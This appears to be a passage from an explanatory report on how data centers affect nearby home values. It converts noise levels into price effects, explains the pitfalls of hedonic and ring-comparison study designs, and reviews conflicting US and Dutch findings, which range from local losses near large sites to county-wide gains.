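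Allroggen, Hansman and colleagues (2026), in *Planes Overhead*, studied new flight paths and runways around airports in Boston, Chicago and Seattle. They modeled noise from radar tracks and used about 86,000 home sales from 2011 and 2016 to compare prices within small areas as the noise changed. One more decibel of DNL lowered prices by 0.61% in Boston, 0.60% in Chicago and 0.97% in Seattle. At a 5% discount rate, the average household would pay $152 a year in Boston, $104 in Chicago and $221 in Seattle to avoid that extra decibel. In Boston and Chicago, aircraft noise below 40 dBA had no significant effect on prices.

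Research on highway noise gives a similar value using a different method. Moretti and Wheeler (2025), in *The Traffic Noise Externality*, studied 1,143 noise barriers in Florida, comparing changes in property prices close to each new barrier with changes 500 to 1,500 meters away, where the barrier makes little difference. Prices rose by 6.8% within 100 meters, by 4.0% from 100 to 200 meters and by 3.2% from 200 to 300 meters. Beyond 300 meters, the effect was not statistically significant.

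The barriers cut noise by about 7 dB on average, so the 6.8% gain works out to 0.9% per decibel. The noise reduction is an engineering estimate, not a measurement at each house. The gain was no smaller where trees already hid the road, and it did not depend on the wind, which suggests that it did not come from the barriers hiding the road or blocking its fumes. Homes near sites where the state had proposed barriers but never built them showed no such gain.

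| Study | Source of the change | Price change per decibel |
|---|---|---|
| Allroggen and colleagues | Flight paths and runways in three cities | 0.6% to 1.0% |
| Kuminoff and Mandia | Flight paths in Phoenix | 1.2% above 55 dB, none below |
| Moretti and Wheeler | Highway barriers in Florida | 0.9% on average |

These are all effects on sale prices, and rents may respond differently.

### From a hum to a house price

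Suppose a data center produces 60 dBA at 500 feet, and the $400,000 house from the earlier examples stands 2,000 feet away. Sound from a small source spreads over a sphere, so each doubling of distance spreads it over four times the area and lowers the level by about 6 dB. The distance doubles twice between 500 and 2,000 feet, so the level at the house is about 48 dBA.

The data center runs day and night, which adds 6.4 dB and gives a DNL of 54.4. The neighborhood already has a DNL of 50 from traffic and other sources. Combining the two by intensity gives

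**10 × log₁₀(10^5.44 + 10^5) = 55.7**

The total rises by 5.7 dB. At 0.6% to 1.0% per decibel, the price falls by 3.4% to 5.7%, or about $13,700 to $22,800. At a 5% discount rate, v is roughly $57 to $95 a month.

The same steps give the effect at other distances:

| Distance from the data center | Level | DNL from the data center | Rise in total DNL | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 54 dBA | 60.4 | 10.8 dB | 6.5% to 10.8% |
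| 2,000 feet | 48 dBA | 54.4 | 5.7 dB | 3.4% to 5.7% |
| 4,000 feet | 42 dBA | 48.4 | 2.3 dB | 1.4% to 2.3% |
| 8,000 feet | 36 dBA | 42.4 | 0.7 dB | 0.4% to 0.7% |

The predicted effect on home prices nearly disappears about a mile and a half from the site. Only about 6% of the area inside that radius is within 2,000 feet of the site, so an average over the whole circle would mostly describe homes where people hear very little of the noise.

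The estimated loss depends on the background noise level. If the DNL was 60 before the data center opened, as it might be beside a busy road, noise at the house 2,000 feet away rises by 1.1 dB and the house loses about 1% of its value at most. In a quiet rural area with a background DNL of 40, the total rises by 14.6 dB, and the same arithmetic gives a loss of 9% to 15%. The rural estimate is an extrapolation, because no home in the three-city study had an increase of more than about 11 dB. It still matters because so many planned sites are rural.

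Errors in the sound level also affect the price estimate. If the true level at the house is 43 dBA, the price falls by 1.6% to 2.7%, and if it is 53 dBA, by 5.9% to 9.9%.

The Phoenix results would give a much smaller loss. If the 55 dB threshold applies to total noise, only the 0.7 dB above it counts, and the price falls by about 0.8%, or $3,400. But Kuminoff and Mandia modeled aircraft noise alone, so the closer match is the data center's own DNL of 54.4, which is below the threshold and implies no loss. They explain the threshold by arguing that other city noise masks quieter aircraft, and that argument is weaker in the countryside. The Florida barrier results suggest a different threshold, one for the change in noise. The estimated gain shrinks to zero for barriers that cut noise by only about 5 dB, though the statistical evidence for that curve is weak.

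### Why aircraft values may not fit a constant hum

Very different patterns of noise can have the same DNL. In an example from the FAA's *Fundamentals of Noise and Sound*, one very loud flight a day and 100 flights each 20 dB quieter both produce a DNL of 65. The Transportation Research Board acknowledges in *Identify How Aircraft Noise Is Described and What It Means* the common criticism that people hear single events, not an average. A data center's neighbors hear a lower, continuous noise instead of separate events, so they don't get the quiet that people under a flight path have between planes.

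Home sales offer one clue about which is worse. When Allroggen and colleagues compared places with the same average noise, prices in Boston and Chicago responded less where heavy air traffic was spread across more days. Taken at face value, that suggests a steady hum costs less than its DNL implies. But they didn't find the pattern in Seattle, and they warn that their measures of noise overlap too much to separate cleanly. Frequent flights are also a poor proxy for continuous sound.

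The hum's low pitch suggests a larger loss. Walls block less low-frequency sound, so a home near a data center can be louder indoors than another home with the same outdoor dBA. Adding the standard's maximum adjustment of 6 dB for a steady tone would raise the predicted loss at 2,000 feet to 6.5–10.8%, the same as the loss predicted at 1,000 feet without it. That adjustment comes from research on annoyance, and nobody has shown that it applies to what home buyers pay.

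The buyers also differ. Allroggen and colleagues studied large metropolitan areas, where people expect some noise. Someone who moved to the country for the quiet may value a decibel of quiet more than the average buyer near an airport does.

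## Designing a house-price study

Researchers can use home prices near airports and highways only to predict how a data center's hum affects home values. To measure the effect directly, they need sale prices for homes near data centers and an estimate of what those homes would have sold for without a data center nearby.

### The simple regression and its main fault

The simplest method is a hedonic regression, which fits one equation to many sales:

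**log(price) = α + β × near + γ × features + error**

Here *near* is 1 for homes within, say, a mile of a data center and 0 for all others, and *features* covers size, age and any other characteristics the researcher has recorded. Because the equation uses the logarithm of price, a β of −0.04 means that nearby homes sell for about 4% less than similar homes farther away. Some researchers replace *near* with the logarithm of distance. A coefficient of 0.02 then means that a home twice as far away sells for about 1.4% more.

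The way developers choose sites can bias the estimate. They look for cheap power, spare grid capacity, fiber-optic cable, suitable land and low taxes, as Alvarez and colleagues point out, and several of these also attract other employers. Fiber routes often follow highways and railways. Suppose good roads and nearby jobs raise the price of homes around a site by 6% and noise from the data center lowers it by 4%. The regression would give +2%, and the noise would wrongly appear to raise prices.

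*Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (Schar School, George Mason University, 2025) reports that 2023 sale prices in northern Virginia were higher nearer to data centers. One would expect this pattern if developers and home buyers want the same locations. A developer's choice of site can also bias the estimated effect downward, if the developer builds on cheap land beside a rail yard where homes already sold at a discount. Adding features to the regression controls only for measured advantages.

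### Comparing rings before and after

A ring comparison uses sales from before and after the data center, both close to the site and farther out:

**log(price) = α + β × near + λ × after + δ × (near × after) + γ × features + error**

Now β absorbs any lasting gap between the rings, such as the 6% from better roads, and λ absorbs price growth common to both. If the mix of homes sold stays the same, the estimate of interest is

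**δ = change in near prices − change in far prices**

Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Geocoded Microdata*, worked out what δ measures on average:

**δ = (effect on near homes − effect on far homes) + (near trend − far trend)**

A *trend* here is the price change that would have happened without the data center. So δ equals the effect on the prices of near homes only if the data center does not affect the prices of far homes and both rings have the same trend.

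### A difference, not a level

Suppose that after a data center opens, homes near it fall in price by 4% and homes farther out rise by 3%. The ring comparison gives −4 − 3 = −7%. If a tenth of the county's homes are near the site, the county average has risen by 2.3%.

The −7% can be read in two ways. If the whole market would have grown by 3% anyway, the data center has cost nearby owners 7%. If the market would have been flat and the 3% comes from jobs and tax revenue that the data center brought, nearby owners have lost 4%. Sales in the two rings are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which reading is right.

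Comparing rings cancels out any effect they share. If the data center raises a utility's rates and every household pays $200 more a year, each home could lose $4,000 in value at a 5% discount rate, but the ring comparison would show none of that loss.

### Using later sites as controls

Pollmann (2020), in *Causal Inference for Spatial Treatments*, starts from an ideal experiment in which a researcher lists plausible sites, chooses some by lottery, builds there, and compares homes near the chosen sites with homes near the others. That experiment doesn't generally justify comparing homes in an inner ring around a site with homes in an outer ring, even with data from before and after construction. A home half a mile from a data center should be compared with a home half a mile from a place where one could have been built.

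Finding those places is the hard part. Pollmann trained an image-recognition network on maps to find locations that resembled the sites of real grocery stores, then measured how much the stores raised the number of visitors to nearby restaurants during the pandemic. For data centers, researchers can use sites announced later, because a site announced in 2025 was probably already plausible in 2021. *Data Centers Lower Nearby Housing Values* (Schlauch and Greenhill, 2026) compares sales near newly announced large data centers with sales in similar areas near data centers announced later.

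They use a stacked event study, a design that generally works like this:

1. For each announcement year, the researcher builds a separate dataset. It holds sales near the sites announced that year and sales near sites that nobody announced until after the study window closes.
2. The researcher counts years from the announcement, so that *k* = −1 is the year before it and *k* = 2 is two years after.
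3. The researcher stacks the datasets and estimates one regression:

**log(price) = area effects + year effects + Σ δₖ × (treated in year k) + γ × features + error**

The area and year effects are separate for each dataset. *Treated* marks homes near the sites announced in that dataset's year, and each δₖ is the price gap in year *k* compared with the gap in the year before the announcement. When sites open in different years, an ordinary regression can use homes near the early sites as controls for the later ones while prices near the early sites are still falling. Stacking avoids this common mistake, which distorts the estimate and can reverse its sign.

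Stacking also works with controls from an outer ring around the same site, which is how Liu used it. The choice of controls matters because a control site two states away doesn't share the new data center's jobs, tax revenue or electricity rates. An estimate that uses distant controls therefore includes those effects and comes closer to the whole change for nearby owners.

Later sites aren't perfect controls. Recent and planned sites are more rural than older ones, so the researcher has to match areas carefully. The newest sites also have no later ones to serve as controls. Projects that counties rejected might serve instead, much as Moretti and Wheeler used highway barriers that Florida proposed but never built. But a county that rejects a data center may differ from one that accepts it, for instance because its residents value quiet more.

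### Where to draw the rings

Suppose a data center lowers prices by 8% within a mile and by 2% between one and two miles, and has no effect beyond that. With homes spread evenly, the choice of rings gives very different estimates:

| Near ring | Far ring | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 mile | 1–2 miles | −6.0% |
| 0–1 mile | 2–4 miles | −8.0% |
| 0–2 miles | 2–4 miles | −3.5% |
| 0–4 miles | 4–6 miles | −0.9% |

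Only the −6.0% estimate gives the wrong average for its near ring, because the far homes also lost value. The −0.9% estimate is correct, but it averages a few badly affected homes with many unaffected ones, so it is easy to misread as "no effect." It still gives the right total loss. If homes are evenly spread and equal in value, with 100 within one mile, there are 400 within two miles and 1,600 within four. A 0.9% loss across the 1,600 homes is about the same total as a 3.5% loss across the 400.

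Researchers often try several sets of rings and call the result robust if it barely changes. Butts shows with simulated data that two wrong choices of rings can give similar estimates that are both too large. Estimates can also vary widely with the choice of ring. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026), which isn't about house prices, reports the same policy's effect as −16%, −5% or −12%, depending on the control ring.

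Butts's remedy is to estimate the effect in many narrow rings and plot it against distance. If the curve levels off at zero well before the outermost ring, the far homes are probably unaffected and can serve as controls. Butts reanalyzed a well-known study of how home prices respond when a sex offender moves in nearby. The original study's near ring was too wide, so it understated the loss for the closest homes and overstated how far the effect reached. Using many rings requires a stronger assumption, that prices at every distance share the same underlying trend, while the two-ring version needs this only on average.

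### When the far ring is affected too

Construction workers who rent in the next town push up prices there, as do families who leave the noisy streets and buy a few miles away. Both raise prices in the far ring and make δ more negative. If residents of the far ring can also hear the hum or see the transmission lines, prices there fall and δ shrinks toward zero.

In *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021), Butts shows that giving partly exposed places their own rings removes this bias, as long as the rings cover every affected place. Moving the control ring outward also helps keep affected places out of the control group, but a town 15 miles away may have different schools, employers and price trends. Nobody yet knows how far the effect of a data center extends. If it reaches nearly nine miles for hyperscale sites, as one estimate mentioned earlier suggests, most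 of a control ring from 5 to 10 miles lies inside the affected area.

### Dates, facility size and earlier trends

Home buyers now react to data centers earlier than they used to. Schlauch and Greenhill found that before 2021, house prices moved mainly when data centers began operating, while for recent projects nearly all of the change came at the announcement.

Using the wrong date can hide much of the effect. Suppose prices near the data center drop by 7.2% at the announcement, two years before opening, and a researcher compares the four years before opening with the four years after. Half of the "before" sales already include the drop, so the estimate is −3.6%. A graph of the yearly δₖ reveals the error because the drop appears two years before opening.

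That step can look like a *pre-trend*, where near and far prices were already diverging before the data center could have affected them. A sudden drop at the announcement suggests an early reaction, while a slow drift over many years suggests that the developer chose a place already in decline or about to boom. A steady gap between near and far prices beforehand is reassuring, but it doesn't prove much when there are few sales. A drift of 1% a year is easy to miss in noisy data, and over five years it adds up to 5%, as large as many of the effects researchers are looking for.

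Averaging over all facilities can also produce false zeros. If 80 small data centers have no effect on prices and 20 large ones lower them by 5%, the average is −1%, which describes neither group. Schlauch and Greenhill restricted their study to large sites and still found bigger declines around the highest-capacity ones. Splitting the sample by size requires each site's capacity, which the commercial dataset described earlier often lacks. Filling the gaps with averages puts some sites in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike.

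### Which homes sell, and how many

A study observes only the homes that sell, so it misses owners who can't find a buyer. The mix of homes sold can also change. If large new houses sold near the site before it opened and small older ones sold afterward, average prices would fall even if no house had lost value. One check is to replace price with floor area or age in the ring comparison, where δ should then be close to zero. The study should also exclude sales to the data center's developer, because those prices reflect the value of the land.

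Comparing two sales of the same house removes much of this problem but discards most of the data. Chen, Mair and Moeltner (2026), in *Recovering Direct Price Effects of Environmental Amenities in Housing Markets*, tested how much that matters. They took about a million real home sales from upstate New York, placed 30 imaginary sites at random, and changed later prices within three kilometers of the sites by 5% on average. They did this 500 times, checking each time how close each method came to the effect they had added.

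| Method | Average error, as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|
| Standard before-and-after regression | 62% |
| Same, with the price of each home feature free to change over time | 53% |
| Same, using only homes that sold more than once | 67% |

Even the best of these regressions misestimated a 5% effect by about 2.7 percentage points on average. When at least 3,000 nearby homes sold after the change, its average error was 45% of the true effect, and adding location details and dropping sales from before 2000 reduced that to 39%. Machine-learning methods were somewhat more accurate in those larger samples. Using a control ring only one kilometer wide could make the estimates much worse, but cutting the outer limit from 10 to 5 kilometers made little difference.

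Rural sites rarely come near 3,000 sales. At the population density of the planned sites, about 780 people live within half a mile. With 2.5 people to a home and 4% of homes selling each year, that is about 12 sales a year, or 60 in five years. It would take around 50 such sites to reach 3,000. Widening the near ring adds sales but dilutes the effect.

Counting sales also overstates how much evidence there is. Homes near the same site share local shocks, such as a factory closure, so 3,000 sales around 30 sites are closer to 30 observations than 3,000. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but in the New York tests the regression's intervals did so only when Chen and colleagues grouped sales by site, which made the intervals much wider.

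### Several data centers close together

In northern Virginia, a home may have four data centers within two miles, each opened in a different year. The same home can count as near one site and far from another, which contaminates the control group of far homes.

Researchers can drop homes near more than one data center, but that removes much of the world's largest data center market from the sample. They can also date exposure from when the first site opened, or estimate the effect of one more data center given those already there, which Pollmann calls a marginal effect.

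An additional data center may have a small effect even where the total effect of all the data centers is large. In the earlier noise example, the first data center raised the day-night level by 5.7 dB at a house 2,000 feet away, but a second, identical one at the same distance would add only 2.4 dB. Schlauch and Greenhill likewise found larger price declines for the first large data center in an area. An estimate from a crowded market could therefore badly understate the loss from the first data center in a county.

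### County studies answer another question

Alvarez and colleagues compared whole counties over periods of 10 to 25 years. To deal with site choice they used *instrumental variables*: factors that shift where data centers go but affect house prices in no other way. In simplified form, they first predict each county's data center growth,

**predicted growth = π₁ × (closeness to fiber × growth in China) + π₂ × (1980 college share × growth elsewhere abroad)**

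and then estimate

**change in house prices = α + β × predicted growth + error**

*Closeness to fiber* is the negative of the county's distance to an old long-haul fiber junction, and *1980 college share* is the county's share of the U.S. urban college population in 1980. *Growth* is the growth in data center revenue abroad, which no single American county could have caused.

Growth in China is the same number for every US county, so all the differences between counties come from old fiber routes and the 1980 population. The method therefore works only if neither would have affected later house prices other than through data centers. That is a strong assumption, because counties with many college-educated city dwellers in 1980 may have gained from the growth of technology and finance whether or not they got data centers. The instruments predict data center growth very well, but that doesn't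 show that the assumption holds. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only within the same state, the estimated effect on house prices shrank by about a quarter but stayed positive.

The county result and a negative ring result can both be right, as in the example where near homes lost 4% and the county average rose by 2.3%. Each design leaves something out:

| Design | Comparison | What cancels out |
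|---|---|---|
| Rings around a site | Near homes and far homes | Jobs, taxes and electricity rates that both rings share |
| Later-announced sites | Homes near early sites and homes near later ones | National trends, and electricity rates if one utility serves both |
| County study | Counties with more and less predicted growth | National effects, and statewide ones when all the counties are in one state |

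A county average can also hide losses next to the site.

### When a price change equals willingness to pay

In earlier sections, we inferred *v*, the yearly cost of the nuisance to a home's occupants, from the fall in the home's price. This inference is reliable when the nuisance affects few homes, buyers know about it, and nothing else changes how they value homes. In that case, quiet homes keep their old prices.

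They don't when noise makes quiet homes scarce, as in the earlier case where yearly rents rose by $480 for quiet homes and fell by $960 for noisy ones. At a 5% discount rate, a $400,000 quiet house is now worth $409,600 and an identical noisy one $380,800. Banzhaf (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences Hedonics*, separates such changes into parts:

- The **total effect** on a noisy house is $380,800 − $400,000 = −$19,200. This is what its owner has lost.
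- The **indirect effect** is $409,600 − $400,000 = +$9,600. The scarcity of quiet homes adds this to every house, noisy or not.
- The **direct effect** is $380,800 − $409,600 = −$28,800. This is the gap between noisy and quiet homes in the new market.

A good ring comparison recovers the direct effect. Because it leaves out price changes common to both rings, it is useful for valuing quiet but a poor guide to an owner's wealth.

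A poorly designed before-and-after study mixes the data center's direct effect with changes in how buyers price everything else. Kuminoff and Pope (2014) called this problem *conflation bias*, as Banzhaf's 2019 draft article explains. Klaiber and Smith (2013), in *Quasi Experiments, Hedonic Models, and Estimating Trade-offs for Local Amenities*, questioned whether such before-and-after estimates measure willingness to pay. Suppose homes near the site already had 5 dB more road noise than homes farther away, and the discount for noise grew everywhere from 0.6% to 1.0% per decibel during the study. The nearby homes would lose 2% relative to the others even if the data center were silent. A study can address this by recording conditions before the data center is built and letting the price of each feature change over time, which also reduced the error in the New York tests.

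With that done, Banzhaf proves that the direct effect is at most the true gain from an improvement and at least the true loss from a nuisance. This is because a household still living in the noisy house could have a quiet one for $28,800 more and chooses not to, so quiet is worth no more than that to it. In Banzhaf's simulations of improvements, the price effect captured 92% of the true gain when changes were small and as little as 75% when they were larger. These percentages may not hold for losses.

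The limit depends on buyers being well informed, and it needs careful interpretation when moving is expensive. Banzhaf extends it to include moving costs, but uses a measure of welfare that counts the cost of moving back. A tenant who has paid to move away from a data center's noise may have lost more than the price gap.

Housing supply can push the estimate the other way. Chakma and Krause found that prices understate the value of clean air wherever builders can respond by building more homes. In their example, Los Angeles and Atlanta both had much cleaner air in 2010 than in 2000. Real house prices rose by 72% in Los Angeles, where building is hard, but by only 5% in Atlanta, where the population grew by 24%. The two cities also differed in many other ways.

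Near a data center, the equivalent error arises when builders put fewer houses on open land, because the smaller supply keeps prices from falling by the full value of the nuisance. The error is probably smaller when comparing rings around a data center than when comparing cities, because buyers can easily choose a house three miles away.

### A checklist for judging a study

1. **Comparison.** Which homes are the controls, and which effects of the data center do they share with the near homes?
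2. **Distance.** Do the results cover several distances, and does the effect reach zero before the control ring begins?
3. **Date.** Do the researchers test announcement and opening separately?
4. **Earlier trends.** Did near and control prices move together for several years beforehand, and how large a drift could the data have missed?
5. **Size.** Are there separate results for large facilities, with measured capacities instead of filled-in averages?
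6. **Homes sold.** Did the age, size or number of homes sold near the site change?
7. **Amount of evidence.** How many sales and how many separate sites are there, and do the confidence intervals group sales by site?
8. **Overlap.** What happens to homes near more than one data center?
9. **Changing tastes.** Can the price of road noise, large lots and other features change over the study period?
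10. **Instrument.** In a county study, could the instrument have raised house prices without any data centers?
11. **Conclusion.** Do the researchers claim a price gap, a loss to owners or a willingness to pay, and does their design measure that one?

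## What house-price studies of data centers have found

The most detailed national study found that a large new data center lowers house prices within a mile by about 7%. Several other studies found no loss, and two groups of economists found that prices rise across the whole county. Many of these results are compatible because the researchers studied different areas and kinds of facility.

### Losses near large data centers

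Schlauch and Greenhill estimate that a large data center lowers house prices within three miles by 3% on average over the following five years. Within one mile, the average fall is 7.2%, or $28,800 on a $400,000 home. If homes are evenly spaced, one-ninth of the homes within three miles are within one mile, so the average fall between one and three miles would be about 2.5%.

Noise probably explains only part of the fall in prices. The data center in the earlier noise example produces 60 dBA at 500 feet in a neighborhood with a background DNL of 50. Its noise would lower prices by an average of 2.2% to 3.6% across the land within a mile, which is at most half of the fall that Schlauch and Greenhill found. Between one and three miles, it would lower them by less than 0.5%. A site ten decibels louder could account for the loss at both distances, but 70 dBA at 500 feet is near the top of reported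 levels. Buyers are probably also avoiding the look of the buildings, the traffic and the power lines, or the chance that the campus will grow.

For recent projects, nearly all of the loss in house prices comes at the announcement, so it reflects what buyers expect. If they expect more noise than the data center makes, prices should recover once it is running. Schlauch and Greenhill found that the declines last at least five years, but only sites announced by 2021 have five years of later sales, and before 2021 prices moved mainly when data centers opened. It's too early to know whether the losses that now come at the announcement will last as long.

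Schlauch and Greenhill estimate the national loss in housing wealth at $20.6 billion. If the affected homes lost an average of 3% of their value, they were worth about $690 billion in total, equivalent to 1.7 million homes at $400,000 each.

Liu found smaller losses in Virginia and Texas. Mid-size and large purpose-built data centers lowered house prices within 1.5 miles by about 1.3% to 1.8%. Small facilities had no detectable effect. Most of these were colocation sites, which take up little land and house computers for many tenants. The average effect across all sites was close to zero.

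Another nationwide study, which The Close describes briefly, found that hyperscale openings lowered nearby prices by 6.8%. Other large facilities showed little sign of the same effect. The loss is close to Schlauch and Greenhill's estimate for the nearest mile, but it extended much farther, fading only beyond about 14 kilometers. The area within that distance is more than eight times the area within three miles. If hyperscale sites affect prices that far away, the national loss could be well above $20.6 billion.

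### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Homes closer to data centers sold for more in northern Virginia in 2023, according to a Schar School analysis. The pattern held for detached houses, townhouses and condos in an area with hundreds of data centers, mostly around Dulles Airport and near Interstate 66. The researchers adjusted for each property's characteristics and location, according to The Close. But they had only one year of sales, so they couldn't check whether those neighborhoods were already more expensive before the data centers arrived.

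Keith Waters, who wrote the study with Terry Clower, gave three possible reasons for the higher prices: nearby amenities, reasonably good planning, and data centers in places "that most people are not aware of." If buyers hadn't noticed the buildings, the result is weak evidence of how a new campus that has been in the local news for a year would affect prices.

Price trends in a single neighborhood are also weak evidence. FXBG Advance's *Home Values and Proximity to Data Centers* reports average sale prices in Great Oak, the Virginia subdivision where Amazon refitted its noisy fans. Prices rose by double-digit percentages in most years after 2019, fell by 7% in the year to June 2024, and rose by 18% the year after. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much they would have risen if the neighborhood had been quiet.

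Real estate agents disagree too. In a survey by the National Association of Realtors, 25% of agents saw a positive effect on nearby home values and 22% saw a negative one, while about a third were unsure.

Realtor.com, a property listings company, compared ZIP codes that got a large data center with similar ones that didn't. According to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*, home prices in the ZIP codes with data centers were about 1% higher in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

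An appraisal study in Indiana found no difference between homes within 1.5 miles of four large data centers and the surrounding market from 2021 to 2026. According to Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern*, Sabey Data Centers commissioned the study from Integra Realty Resources while seeking approval for a 250-megawatt campus near Indianapolis. Local officials have since approved the campus. Sabey's interest in the result is a reason to check the method, whose main weakness is the small number of sites. With four data centers, one new school or factory closure could hide a loss of several percent.

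In a master's thesis on the Netherlands, van Tilburg used a difference-in-differences design and estimated that prices of nearby homes rose by 5.27% after a data center was developed. Van Tilburg suggests that Dutch planning policy may partly explain the increase. A gain that large could also come from other development that planners allowed in the same area, such as roads and offices.

### House prices across the county

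The price effects measured in county studies also include the effect of the local growth that a data center brings. In the May version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues used a house price index that starts at 100 in 1995 and reaches about 209 in the average county by 2020. They estimated that an increase of one in the logarithm of a county's cumulative data center revenue added 17.7 points to the index. Doubling the revenue would therefore add about 12 points, or 6% of the average 2020 price.

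In a comparison of counties within the same state, doubling the revenue added about 9 points, or 4.5%. So the result doesn't depend on data centers being more common in states where house prices were rising quickly anyway.

Other figures from the May version raise doubts about the size of the effect. The same increase in revenue added 23.9 points by 2005, near the peak of the national housing boom, but only 8.1 points by 2010, after the crash. That could happen if the counties predicted to attract data centers had more volatile housing markets. Another estimate, included as a diagnostic, implies that having any data center added 77 points, more than a third of the average 2020 price, which is implausibly large for a typical data center.

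Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced their instruments, which used the 1980 college population. The new instrument combines the growth of large facilities outside the United States with measures of where the terrain made long fiber routes cheap to build and where data centers could connect to those routes. They still find a sustained increase in house prices, and the new instrument doesn't systematically predict how counties were changing before the modern expansion of data centers.

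Infrastructure can predict local growth for reasons unrelated to data centers. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) tried an instrument based on the number of high-voltage substations in each county. The instrument also predicted job growth in manufacturing and finance, which data centers are unlikely to cause, so they used it only as a rough cross-check.

Bahar and Wright originally based their main estimates on 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024, leaving out northern Virginia and other established hubs. They compared each county with a weighted mix of counties without data centers, chosen to match its earlier job growth. House prices were 2.0% higher after six years, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

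Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* covers about 1,500 facilities, roughly twice as many as the same researchers' earlier study. Its controls are now places where companies announced a data center and then canceled it. With these controls, it finds that home prices rise by 2% to 5%.

The estimates for workers changed much more. The May version reported wage gains of about 3% and roughly 4,400 extra private-sector jobs in the median county. The latest results show no change in wages and imply only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Homeowners still gain, but workers who hope to buy a home face higher prices without higher pay.

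It's also unclear why prices rise. In a county with 60,000 homes, 200 new workers would fill about 0.3% of them, which is too few to raise prices by 2% to 5%. Construction workers may add to demand for a while, and buyers may pay more for lower property taxes or better schools. The controls are only 52 canceled projects, and they may also explain part of the gap. If some developers canceled because the local economy was weakening, prices there would have lagged anyway.

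In *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, Yue and Zeng compared counties that got a data center with similar counties that didn't, and found that building permits rose by 16.1%. If many of those permits are for homes, the new supply will limit how much house prices rise. Alvarez and colleagues object that companies choose counties they expect to grow, so some of the increase in permits might have happened without a data center.

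In contrast to the county estimates, a working paper from June found that house prices grew more slowly in communities with data center development, according to The Close. Researchers have not yet explained why the results differ.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Data centers | Area | Change in house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlauch and Greenhill | Large, US | Within 1 mile | −7.2% |
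| Schlauch and Greenhill | Large, US | Within 3 miles | −3% |
| Study described by The Close | Hyperscale, US | Fades beyond about 9 miles | −6.8% |
| Liu | Mid-size and large, Virginia and Texas | Within 1.5 miles | −1.3% to −1.8% |
| Liu | All sizes, Virginia and Texas | Within 1.5 miles | About zero |
| Indiana appraisal, in Bisnow | Four large sites | Within 1.5 miles | No difference |
| Realtor.com, in Atlanta Agent Magazine | Large, US | ZIP code | About +1% in the first year, then none |
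| Schar School | All sizes, northern Virginia | By distance | Higher when closer |
| van Tilburg | Netherlands | Nearby homes | +5.27% |
| Bahar and Wright, in Brookings | First large site, US | Local labor market | +2% to +5% |
| Alvarez and colleagues | All sizes, US | County | About +6% for each doubling of data center revenue |

Facility size is the most consistent explanation. Liu, Schlauch and Greenhill, and the study in The Close all found larger losses near larger sites. The Schar School analysis included data centers of all sizes in a region with many older ones, so a loss near the largest facilities would be hardest to see in that study.

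Realtor.com may have found no lasting effect because ZIP code averages can hide losses near a data center. Suppose a tenth of the homes in a ZIP code are within a mile of the data center and lose 7.2% of their value, another three-tenths lose 2.5%, and the rest lose nothing. The average loss is only about 1.5%. A small increase in housing demand could offset that, even though the closest owners have lost a substantial amount.

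Distance doesn't explain why Schlauch and Greenhill found a larger loss than Liu. If homes are evenly spaced, their figures imply an average loss of about 4.6% within 1.5 miles, roughly three times Liu's estimate.

The choice of start date may account for much of that gap. Liu measured the effect from the completion of each data center, so some of the "before" sales may already include a price drop at the announcement. In the earlier example, this mistake halved the estimate, which would reduce 4.6% to 2.3%. The error matters less for older sites.

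The difference in control groups should widen the gap. Liu's ring comparison leaves out any local boom, while Schlauch and Greenhill's estimate may include some of it, so Liu should have found the bigger fall. But Liu could have found the smaller fall if homes in the control ring, 5 to 10 miles out, also lost value, which is possible given the 14-kilometer estimate.

The mix of places studied probably matters too. Many Virginia homes already had several data centers nearby when the next one opened, and home prices fall more around the first data center in an area.

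The Indiana study is harder to reconcile because it covered large sites over a short distance. An average loss of 4.6% should be visible in a big sample, but the study had only four sites, so its finding of no difference doesn't rule out a loss of that size.

### How nearby losses and county gains can both be true

Home values can fall near a data center even as the county average rises. Suppose a county has 60,000 homes worth $400,000 each. About 11,200 of them would be within three miles of the data center if the surrounding area were as densely populated as the census tracts where companies plan to build. If those homes lose 3% of their value, or $12,000 each, and the other 48,800 gain 3%, the nearby owners lose $134 million in total, the other owners gain $586 million, and the county average rises by 1.9%.

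The result depends on the size of the county. In a county with 20,000 homes and the same 11,200 near the site, only 8,800 homes gain, and the average falls by about 0.4%.

If the growth that raised prices by 3% farther from the site also raised prices near it by the same amount, the nuisance lowered the average home's price by about 6% within three miles and about 10% within one mile.

A gain of several hundred million dollars across the county goes to owners who live farther from the site, so it doesn't compensate anyone nearby. Taxes on the data center could pay for compensation, but only if the county decides to use them that way.

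This arithmetic reconciles Schlauch and Greenhill's results with Bahar and Wright's, but it doesn't settle how large the county gain is. It also can't reconcile a loss that extends nearly nine miles with Schlauch and Greenhill's finding that the effect is highly localized. A loss that wide would cover most of a small county, leaving few homes whose gains could make the average positive.

### Large rural campuses

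Companies plan to put most new data centers in rural areas, where the evidence is weakest. Schlauch and Greenhill found larger price declines in urban locations, which suggests smaller declines in rural ones. But a new rural campus is often both hyperscale and the first in its area, which suggests larger declines.

The noise estimates suggest larger losses in rural areas, because a hum is more noticeable in a quiet place. Rural prices might still fall less, because rural sites often have more land between the equipment and the nearest house. Owners near a campus may also hope to sell their land to a developer, which would support prices even if the homes became less pleasant.

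The usual distance bands are harder to apply to the newest campuses because of their size. If Meta's 3,650-acre Hyperion site were a circle, its radius would be about 1.3 miles. A researcher who measured from its center would find no homes within a mile and might put a house next to the fence in the one-to-three-mile band. Studies of these campuses should measure distance from the property line or the noisy equipment.

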